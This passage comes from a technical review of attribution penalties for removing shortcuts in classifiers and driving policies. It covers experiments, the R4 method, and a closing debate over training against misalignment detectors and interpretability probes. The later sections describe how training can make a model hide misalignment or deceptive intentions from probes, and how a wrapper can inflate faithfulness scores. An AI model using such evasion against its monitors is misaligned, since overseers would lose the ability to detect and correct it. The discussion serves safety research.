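On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary training reached on data with no such correlation. Yet its attributions overlapped slightly less with the boxes than before. On hearts, training on shuffled images had the highest AUC, but again the overlap did not improve. Across all the X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUC and overlap, and they came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has overfitted.

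Most of that mismatch comes from methods that don't act on attributions. Of the two that do, GradMask improved both measures on both tasks, while Ross and colleagues' penalty improved neither by a meaningful amount. On pneumonia, GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49 on a test set that reverses the shortcut, which suggests that the network relied much less on the view, even if it learned little about pneumonia in its place. Viviano and colleagues give this result little credit because an AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. Overall, the experiments are better evidence that a model can behave well without good attributions than that penalties on attributions improve only the attributions.

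Masks also have limits. The side from which a patient is X-rayed changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network can detect the view from pixels inside the mask. A convolutional filter learned inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to a particular part of the image. In that case, no mask can separate it from the features that should matter.

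### Guiding one map and checking the others

Researchers can check whether a penalty changed more than the attributions it targeted even in ordinary text, which has no artificial cue like the corner squares. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) did this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using a language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each training sentence came with a *rationale*, a set of words that justify the label, and the loss penalised differences between the rationale and one attribution method's scores.

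They guided three kinds of attribution: the attention weights in the network's top layer, *attention rollout* (which combines the attention weights of all the layers), and gradient times input. After training, they scored the network with these three methods and with others they had not used in training, such as DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers.

They also varied how strictly training enforced the guidance. The usual approach adds the explanation loss to the classification loss, with a weight that developers choose for good classification. The stricter approach solves

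$$\min_\theta L_{\text{class}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

where $b$ is close to the lowest explanation loss that the network can reach when it trains on nothing else.

In the table, the plausibility columns give the chance, in percent, that a word in the rationale gets a higher score than a word outside it. The F1 columns measure classification, where 100 is perfect. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

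| Training | Plausibility: top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1: original domain | F1: longer film reviews | F1: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Added loss, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Added loss, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Strict, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
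| Strict, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Strict, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 90.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Training with the usual loss on top-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention weights but hardly changed the other columns. A further method, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5. When scored layer by layer, only the top layer improved. By that layer, each position already holds information from the rest of the sentence, so the network can attend to the approved words and still use the others. This is close to what flattened L does, although this network is large and was not designed to do so.

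The gains on new domains were small and varied between runs, so the guided map and the F1 scores alone don't establish that relying on better words made the classifier more robust. On the longer film reviews, the average rose by 2.1 points, but runs without guidance had a standard deviation of 4.4. Ferreira and colleagues think guidance helps partly by reducing the number of runs that generalise badly.

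Guiding rollout or gradient times input with the added loss barely changed any map, because training favored classification over reducing the explanation loss. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the explanation loss more weight, that loss fell and the classification loss rose, faster for rollout than for attention. Only the strict version with rollout or gradient times input changed the whole set of attributions. This is the study's best evidence that a network's reliance on words had shifted, but classification got worse in the original domain and in every new one.

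The drop may mean that the rationales left out useful words. Ferreira and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut, so a classifier's use of words outside the rationale wasn't necessarily a mistake. For the same reason, the results can't show whether strict guidance would remove a shortcut that mattered.

In *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained models to recognise what chatbot users want, with an Integrated Gradients penalty that guided the models towards the main verb and the words that depend on it. For the language model BERT on questions about air travel, the attributions' agreement with the marked words rose from 0.315 to 0.346 for Integrated Gradients. It also rose from 0.26 to 0.298 for LIME, which the penalty did not use.

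The faithfulness measures gave mixed results. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's output when the top words are removed, worsened from 0.49 to 0.45 for BERT but improved from 0.42 to 0.45 for a smaller network. Sufficiency improved for both. Accuracy on the travel questions rose by 0.4 points for BERT and about two points for the smaller network. But the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so any word that was a misleading clue in training probably worked in the test too.

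### Supervising class maps with human annotations

A *class activation map* is a weighted sum of the channels in an image classifier's last convolutional layer, using the weights for one class. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) trained networks to make this map highlight the edges of the image. This usually worked, and the paper reports that it did not harm performance. However, the map of the difference between the two classes still tended to highlight more plausible regions, such as the chest in an X-ray. The classifier's decision depends on the difference between the two logits, so changing the map for one logit need not change which features the decision relies on.

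Piland and colleagues then tested whether it helps to supervise both classes' maps. Their baseline matched only the correct class's map to human annotations. The "difference" method matched the difference map to the annotations instead, and the "per-class" method also trained the wrong class's map to match the inverse of the annotations. The "contrast" method trained the wrong class's map to be the inverse of the correct class's map. The table gives the AUC over ten runs with the standard deviation.

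| Task | Baseline | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |
| Fake irises, new kinds of fake | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.790 ± 0.089 |
| Synthetic faces, new sources | 0.602 ± 0.029 | 0.651 ± 0.041 | 0.651 ± 0.023 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

Two of the methods helped on faces, and none helped on X-rays. Piland and colleagues count the contrast method as a success because it did slightly better on both tasks that involved new kinds of images, but its gain on irises is tiny compared with the variation in results. Since the baseline also used human annotations, the comparison doesn't show what guidance adds to ordinary training. The AUC also can't show whether the models improved on faces because they relied on the annotated regions or because the extra loss had some other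 effect.

### Higher faithfulness scores for the same explanations

High comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be weak evidence about which features a model relies on. Hsia and colleagues show this by raising a text classifier's scores with a wrapper that detects whether the text is intact, reduced to the highlighted words, or missing them. The wrapper passes intact text to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations stay the same as long as the detection is correct. It reports zero confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words are missing, and full confidence when only those words are present.

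If a classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and still 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to zero, which raises the score to its maximum of 0.7.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. It even raised the comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME, the best of the real attribution methods without a wrapper, scored 0.38.

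An alternative benchmark, EVAL-X, scores the highlighted words with a separate model trained on randomly masked text. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Hsia and colleagues found that simple encoding schemes could still get the best possible scores.

They built the wrapper deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that an attribution penalty would make a network learn the same behavior. Still, the results mean that higher comprehensiveness after training, as in Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's smaller network, is not enough evidence that the explanations or the decisions improved.

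### What the successful cases had in common

The clearest successes were on images where the pixels containing the shortcut were known and hiding them removed nothing useful. The other cases lacked at least one of these conditions, or used a test that couldn't reveal the effect.

| Case | Could a mask isolate the shortcut? | Did the test break it? | Result of attribution penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
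| Digits and clothes with squares | Yes | Yes | The gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy |
| Crosses with a box | Yes | Yes | Less reliance on the box, but unstable training |
| Chest X-rays | Only partly | Yes | GradMask helped; Ross and colleagues' penalty did not |
| Skin lesions with patches | The patch, but perhaps not other shortcuts | Unclear | Better maps, same accuracy |
| Film reviews | No known shortcut | New domains only | Better guided map, or broader changes with worse classification |

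Friedrich and colleagues also repeated their experiments with incomplete and arbitrary masks. On digits, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 percentage points with correct masks, 19.6 with incomplete ones and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. On clothes, the gains were 31.1, 24.2 and 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came from the information in the masks. CDEP, another of the six methods, gained 18.2 points on digits with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones. Its penalty apparently helps for some reason unrelated to what the user marked.

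A few dozen images with good masks were enough for the gradient penalty to stop the network from relying on the squares. The penalty also worked on a network that had already trained for 50 passes through the data and learned the shortcut.

In the X-ray experiments, Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point on validation data that reversed the shortcut, as the test data did. This was a further advantage, because a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such data. Other measures may not be a good substitute. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, neither classification performance nor the plausibility of the explanations in the original domain predicted which runs would do well on new text.

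Using a mask can also worsen performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When view and pneumonia were not correlated, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and training on shuffled images lowered it to 0.50. With either of the two gradient penalties, it was 0.75.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Studies of game-playing agents often lack good measurements of either the attributions or the features the agent relies on. Beylier and colleagues note that researchers typically draw saliency maps for a single agent in a few states and interpret them by eye.

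*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured both attributions and returns. Its method, SCPL, builds on Bertoin and colleagues' SGQN, which trains Q-values to depend on the highest-scoring pixels. SCPL applies SGQN's loss to altered images as well as the originals. It also trains the policy to choose similar actions for both, and trains the network to predict rewards and what happens next.

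The table covers Bertoin and colleagues' "hard" tests, which are five simulated control tasks with moving video backgrounds. SVEA is an earlier method that learns from altered images without using attributions. The overlap column gives an F1 score for how well the attributions match the task-relevant pixels.

| Method | Overlap | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.463 | 747 |
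| SCPL | 0.566 | 853 |

SCPL had the highest overlap and the highest return, but SVEA and SGQN had almost identical overlap even though SGQN's return was 60% higher. SGQN scored slightly higher than SVEA on another overlap measure, at 0.862 against 0.833. On either measure, overlap explains little of the difference in return between these two methods. The maps also come from guided backpropagation, so the overlap may depend more on edges in the image than on the network.

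Tests of SCPL's separate parts suggest that its attribution loss helps. The standard SAC algorithm had a return of 145. Adding the part of SCPL that contains the attribution loss raised this to 733, but that part also trains the Q-values on altered images. SVEA, which trains Q-values in much the same way but without the attribution loss, scored 467. The loss may therefore account for a good share of the 266-point difference, if the set-ups were otherwise comparable. Training the policy to act consistently, which doesn't use attributions, added another 86 points.

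In a driving simulator, SCPL's vehicles travelled an average distance of 352 in unfamiliar weather, compared with 208 for the next-best method. The gap was much smaller in training weather, at 643 to 614. The weather tests changed the light, the rain and the road surface but, like the video backgrounds, didn't move or remove anything that had indicated the right action during training. If a lamp had always accompanied an obstacle in the simulator, and still did in the rain, a policy like L could have driven just as far as one like O.

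Other recent work also leaves this question open. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses learned feature weights to reshape an agent's rewards in a simple taxi game, and reports more stable training and better convergence than a standard DQN. The weights identify sensible subgoals, such as having a passenger on board. Li and colleagues compare returns and robustness to noise for their Shapley-weighted actor. These results don't show which of two features a policy would follow if the two had always agreed in training and then conflicted. Beechey and colleagues compute Shapley scores for predictions, but leave their possible use in guiding learning to future work.

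A study of imitation learning comes closer to answering the question. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human experts looked while playing Atari games or driving in a simulator, then used a training loss to focus the policy on those places. They aimed to reduce the kind of causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues found with the dashboard light. They report that their improvement over plain imitation was about 179% larger than the improvement from other methods in Atari, and 76% larger in the driving simulator. If another method added 10 points in Atari, for example, theirs would add about 28.

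That result fits the pattern in the image experiments, since an expert's gaze works as a mask. But unlike an imitator, which learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so changing which features it relies on can change which states it visits. The gains Sun and colleagues report therefore do not show whether an attribution loss can make such an agent give up a shortcut that still earns reward, or only helps it ignore background it doesn't need.

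## What makes attribution-based training safer, and should it be done at all?

Attribution penalties have removed some shortcuts, but networks have kept using others even when the attribution maps looked better. Some proposed remedies make it harder for a network to satisfy the penalty without changing how it makes decisions. Others leave attributions out of the loss and use them only to check the network.

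### Penalising the slope around each input

Flattened L escapes the gradient penalty because its slope on the lamp is zero at exactly the two inputs where the penalty measures it. Ghitu and colleagues therefore measure the slope at nearby inputs too. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert_2$$

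Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $m$ is 1 for features marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$ to the marked features only. The maximum is taken at the change that makes the gradient on those features largest. For flattened L at (1,1), dimming the lamp from 1 to 0.9 exposes a slope of $48 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or about 4.3, which training can then reduce.

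If the output's slope with respect to the lamp is at most $\delta$ while the lamp changes by up to $\epsilon$, the output can change by at most $\delta\epsilon$. The logit difference for braking is 4 at (1,1), so a policy whose slope stays below 4 as the lamp goes from lit to dark will still favour braking when the lamp fails.

But the limit applies only inside the region. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a policy could be flat down to a brightness of 0.9 and change its decision below that. Tilted L comes close to this: its slope is only 0.24 at 0.9 but 24 when the lamp is dark.

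Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a real network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- Rand-R4 tries a fixed number of random changes and keeps the worst result.
- Adv-R4 starts at the training input and takes repeated steps in whichever direction increases the result, staying within the allowed region.
- Cert-R4 starts with the range of values that each marked feature can take and computes a range for every quantity in the network, forwards and then backwards, until it has a range that must contain every possible gradient.

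The first two can miss the worst case. Cert-R4 avoids this by computing an upper limit, but the limit is too high. For flattened L with the lamp between 0.9 and 1, interval arithmetic on $48x_2(1-x_2)$ gives a limit of 4.8, while the true maximum is 4.3, and such errors grow from layer to layer. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for the two largest networks they used, ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

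The paper's formulas for the three approximations also differ from the objective above, because they measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training input instead of how large it is. The original policy L has a slope of 8 everywhere, so its gradient never changes and these formulas would give it a penalty of zero. Adding the size of the gradient at the training input would fix this, because the sum is always at least as large as the maximum in the objective.

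Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on classifiers, not policies. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, on its worst group of test examples. IBP-Ex is an earlier method by Heo, Piratla and colleagues that penalises changes in the output, rather than in the gradient, when the marked features change.

| Data | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | IBP-Ex | IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
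|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with squares | 22 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 95 |
| Skin images with squares | 48 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 78 |
| Film reviews with a planted name | 0 | 65 | – | – | 74 | 83 | – |
| Skin lesions with patches | 52 | 63 | 70 | 71 | 78 | 67 | 72 |
| Plants on distinctive backgrounds | 53 | 65 | 72 | 76 | 66 | 79 | 82 |

The paper says that R4 consistently reduces test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. By average accuracy, Cert-R4 made between 12% (skin lesions) and 57% (digits) fewer errors than IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty. Some of the differences in the table are well within the variation between runs. On skin lesions, Cert-R4's lead over that combination is less than one point, and its standard deviation is nine.

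R4 also needs few annotations. Ghitu and colleagues report that it works with 20% of the training examples annotated, and on the digits Cert-R4 did about as well with some of the masks missing as with all of them. The squares always appear in a corner, so a network that learns to ignore the corners in some images probably ignores them in the rest. A dashboard lamp also stays in one place, but a shortcut that moves might need more annotations. Oversized masks did the most damage because they also suppressed useful features, while undersized ones did little harm.

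R4 can't suppress a shortcut that nobody has marked. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when there are several shortcuts, suppressing some can make a model rely more on the others. If a warning tone always sounded when the lamp lit up, a penalty on the lamp alone could produce a policy that brakes for the tone.

### Keeping only the directions the data take

Anders and colleagues change the explanation instead of the penalty. They keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold, so two models that agree on all the data get the same explanation, however much their full gradients differ.

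Those directions are hard to find. For images of digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. The photographs in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and used the directions in which the rebuilt image changed most with the code. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they expect larger sets of photographs such as ImageNet to be harder still.

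Anders and colleagues tested the projection on classifiers they had retrained so that every attribution map showed the number 42. The retraining changed accuracy by only about 0.2%. After projection, the maps of the original and retrained classifiers looked alike again. They then tried training a classifier to fake the projected maps, with much less success.

A projected gradient would, however, have a serious flaw as a training signal. When the obstacle's closeness and the lamp's brightness are always equal, policies O, L and tilted L all have the projected gradient (4, 4). A penalty on the lamp's projected score would therefore penalize O as much as L, and it would reach zero only if the policy stopped responding to both the obstacle and the lamp. The slopes off the data can be faked, but before the lamp fails, only they distinguish O from L. Projection can therefore defend against doctored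 explanations, but it can't remove a shortcut that never fails in training.

It would also be harder to use with reinforcement learning. An agent reaches new states as it improves, so the directions would need to be re-estimated repeatedly.

### Changing the suspect feature instead

A developer who suspects that the policy relies on the lamp can skip attributions and train on inputs where the lamp doesn't match the right action. In the example, they would add (1,0), where the right action is to brake, and (0,1), where it is to drive on. The table compares the usual loss on these two inputs with the slopes R4 would find around the original inputs.

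| Policy | Steepest lamp slope, lamp changed by up to 0.1 | Steepest lamp slope, lamp changed by up to 1 | Usual loss on the two new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| L | 8 | 8 | 8.04 |
| Flattened L | 4.3 | 12 | 8.04 |
| Padded L | 8 | 8 | 8.04 |
| Tilted L | 0.24 | 24 | 8.04 |

The new inputs expose every version of L equally, because the loss now depends on the decision that matters. This method requires no more information than the penalty, since both require someone to specify that the lamp is irrelevant. It also takes less compute, because a gradient penalty requires differentiating the network twice.

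In a simulator, the developer can break the lamp in some episodes so that the reward penalizes relying on it. With the penalties used earlier (1 for stopping and 100 for a collision), L's average return next to an obstacle with a dark lamp is about −98, compared with about −3 for O. If only one episode in 100 had an obstacle and a dark lamp, L would still average about 0.95 points less per episode than O, which is nearly the penalty for stopping.

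Some evidence for this approach comes from classifiers. In the chest X-ray experiments by Viviano and colleagues, training on images with shuffled backgrounds beat both gradient penalties. IBP-Ex, which also works without attributions, did about as well as the gradient penalty on the two datasets with squares. It averaged higher on the skin lesions and plants, but those results varied widely between runs.

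R4 did better than IBP-Ex in most of these comparisons, and flattened L illustrates a possible reason. Dimming its lamp to 0.9 changes the logit difference by only 0.22, so an output penalty would be very small, but the slope at that point is already 4.3. This advantage exists only for small changes, since switching the lamp off changes the output by 8. Ghitu and colleagues did not include a comparison with classifiers trained on digits whose squares have random shades, which would be equivalent to breaking the lamp.

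Attribution penalties are more useful when the developer has only recordings and can't change the feature convincingly. Painting over a lamp in a video may leave a smudge, and the policy could learn to ignore the lamp only when the smudge is present. A gradient penalty needs no replacement image, and it covers thousands of marked pixels at once. Attributions can also help identify which feature to change.

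### Checks that training never sees

Once training has pushed the lamp's gradient towards zero, a small gradient is only weak evidence that the policy ignores the lamp. The developer needs other evidence, and the obvious candidate is a second attribution method that wasn't used in training.

That method has to fail in different circumstances from the one used in training. Anders and colleagues used a single retrained network to fake the maps of three methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Tilted L likewise gets a perfect result from both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, so a developer who trained with the gradient and checked with Integrated Gradients would learn nothing from their agreement. Occlusion is a better check on a gradient penalty because it makes a large change to the input and so fails in different circumstances.

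The strongest check is to intervene, for example by breaking a lamp in test drives, and judge only the policy's behaviour. These tests can also lose their value if the developer trains on them. A policy trained on drives with a dark lamp may handle a dark lamp correctly but still brake for no reason when the lamp sticks on, flickers or changes colour. The tests should therefore include kinds of failure that were not used in training.

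### Choosing between finished models

A developer can train several policies without adding attributions to the loss, then use attributions to decide which one to keep. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical argument for this. The argument is about testing whether AI systems are *aligned*, meaning that they do what their developers intend, but it applies to any flawed test.

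Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned system, and that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that every misaligned system that fails the test would pass after a tiny change to its weights. If the developers train against the test, they will probably hide misalignment from the test without removing it, so the chance of an aligned system stays at about 10%. If they instead discard each system that fails and start again, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of all runs produce an aligned system that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that passes. They would need between five and six runs on average.

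Selection applies less pressure than a penalty because it gives the training process little information about the test. Choosing one policy out of 20 conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, while a penalty provides information at every step about how to adjust each weight to improve the score. Training with a penalty can therefore build flattened L gradually, whereas selection can find it only if ordinary training happens to produce it.

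Selection is still a form of optimisation. MacDermott notes that developers usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing models at random until one passes, and that they usually want the highest score they can get. They can therefore overfit to a validation test too, although this tends to be a much smaller problem than overfitting in training. Selection also can't help much if good models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

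A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the runs are not independent. They share data, methods and often developers, so each failure makes success on the next run less likely. Suppose the share of runs that produce an aligned system is equally likely to be 20% or zero, which again averages 10%. If the first run passes MacDermott's test, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If ten runs fail before one passes, the chance that the passing run is aligned is 19%. For the driving policies, if the lamp never fails in training and is easier to detect than the obstacle, all 20 runs may produce something like L, and then no test could find an O among them.

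The reply also disputes that keeping the test out of training is always better. With *odds* meaning the ratio of aligned to misaligned systems,

$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the fraction, but it may also raise the odds that a system is aligned before it is tested. In MacDermott's example, the initial odds are 1 to 9 and the fraction is 9, so a system that passes has an even chance of being aligned. If training on the test made the test useless but produced aligned systems 60% of the time, the developers would be better off and would need only one run. If it produced them 30% of the time, the developers would be worse off. The reply recommends using good tests on trial runs to find out which training ideas to abandon.

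Training on the signal worked for the digits with squares. The gradient could no longer serve as independent evidence, but that evidence wasn't needed because test images with random squares showed directly how much the penalty had helped.

### The dispute over interpretability signals

In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated the same trade-off for interpretability in general, which includes methods that read a network's internal activations. One common tool, the *probe*, is a small classifier trained to detect something in those activations, such as whether a language model is making up a fact.

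One side wants to keep such tools as a held-out check. If developers penalise whatever a probe detects, the model can lower the penalty by changing its behaviour or by representing the same thing in a form that the probe can't detect, and the probe's output won't show which happened. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still inspect its written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations as well, they may have nothing left to inspect. MacDermott takes this side and calls training against a misalignment detector "doomed". OpenAI takes a similar precaution with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. One of the guidelines it published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is that automated graders should not see that reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express'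 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The other side considers this an empirical question whose answer depends on the method. All training optimises some imperfect measure, including ratings of behaviour, and whether an internal measure stays accurate depends on how easily training can produce a model that evades it. If training can change the behaviour more easily than it can hide it, it will tend to change the behaviour. Training against one probe may also leave other tools intact. Researchers could test this by training against one detector and measuring how well the others still work.

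Much of the argument in 2026 concerned Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath proposes using such tools to control what a model learns from each training example. In his illustration, ordinary training on a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate teaches the model both the maths and the style. Goodfire wants to split each update into labelled parts and, in this case, keep only the maths.

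McGrath agrees that the simplest ways of doing this fail. If the developer deletes the pirate part of each update, the model learns the style another way, because the data still reward it. Training a model directly against a probe can likewise teach it to fool the probe. His principle is "not fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention shouldn't oppose what the training data teach.

One application trains a language model to avoid made-up facts, using a reward from a probe that runs on a frozen copy of the model. The model can't improve its score by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never reads them. McGrath reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model's own activations. This is Goodfire's account of its own work. The model might learn to write false statements that the probe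 doesn't detect on the frozen copy, so checking the facts independently would be a stronger test than running the probe again.

Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, questioned whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. The worry is that guiding training with interpretability tools gradually makes the tools unreliable, while harmful behaviour goes undetected. Splitting updates into labelled parts does not obviously remove this risk, because the model can still learn the unwanted behaviour through parts that nobody has labelled correctly.

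McGrath responds to the general concern by proposing to train with one set of tools and test with another. Fast tools would run during training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. He acknowledges that the two sets may share assumptions, which limits how independent they can be, and that all such solutions are still hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether to develop these methods before anyone has shown that a held-out check remains reliable after training with them.

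### What carries over to feature attributions

The argument about held-out checks applies to attributions too. A gradient that has been part of the loss is poor evidence about the policy, and a second method helps only if it fails in different ways. McGrath's principle also applies. If the lamp is slightly more reliable than the obstacle in the training data, a penalty on the lamp works against the usual loss, and training favors a policy that hides its use of the lamp. If the obstacle predicts the right action equally well, the policy can switch to it without raising the usual loss. But flattening L doesn't raise that loss either, so the principle makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

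Goodfire's use of a frozen copy doesn't work for attribution penalties. A frozen copy can evaluate text that another model wrote, but its attributions describe its own weights, so they can't show whether the policy in training still relies on the lamp. An attribution penalty has to use the current weights, which training can adjust to satisfy the penalty. Yao and colleagues' frozen teacher only supplies the target map, and the student's own map still has to match it.

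The most serious concern on the held-out side applies mainly to internal activations. If training leads a language model to represent an intention to deceive in a new form, developers may lose their only sign of it, because a deceptive model could behave well in every test they can think of. The features in an attribution, by contrast, are parts of the input, which training can't change. Anyone with a simulator can still switch the lamp off and see whether the vehicle stops, however the policy represents the lamp.

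Spoiling an attribution therefore does less harm than spoiling a deception probe, so experiments with attribution penalties carry less risk. But a developer with a simulator, which makes the penalty safe to try, often doesn't need the penalty because they can train the policy on broken lamps directly. The case for a penalty is strongest when the policy is trained on recordings, a known shortcut is hard to edit out of them, and the developer has set aside for testing a few real cases in which the shortcut failed.
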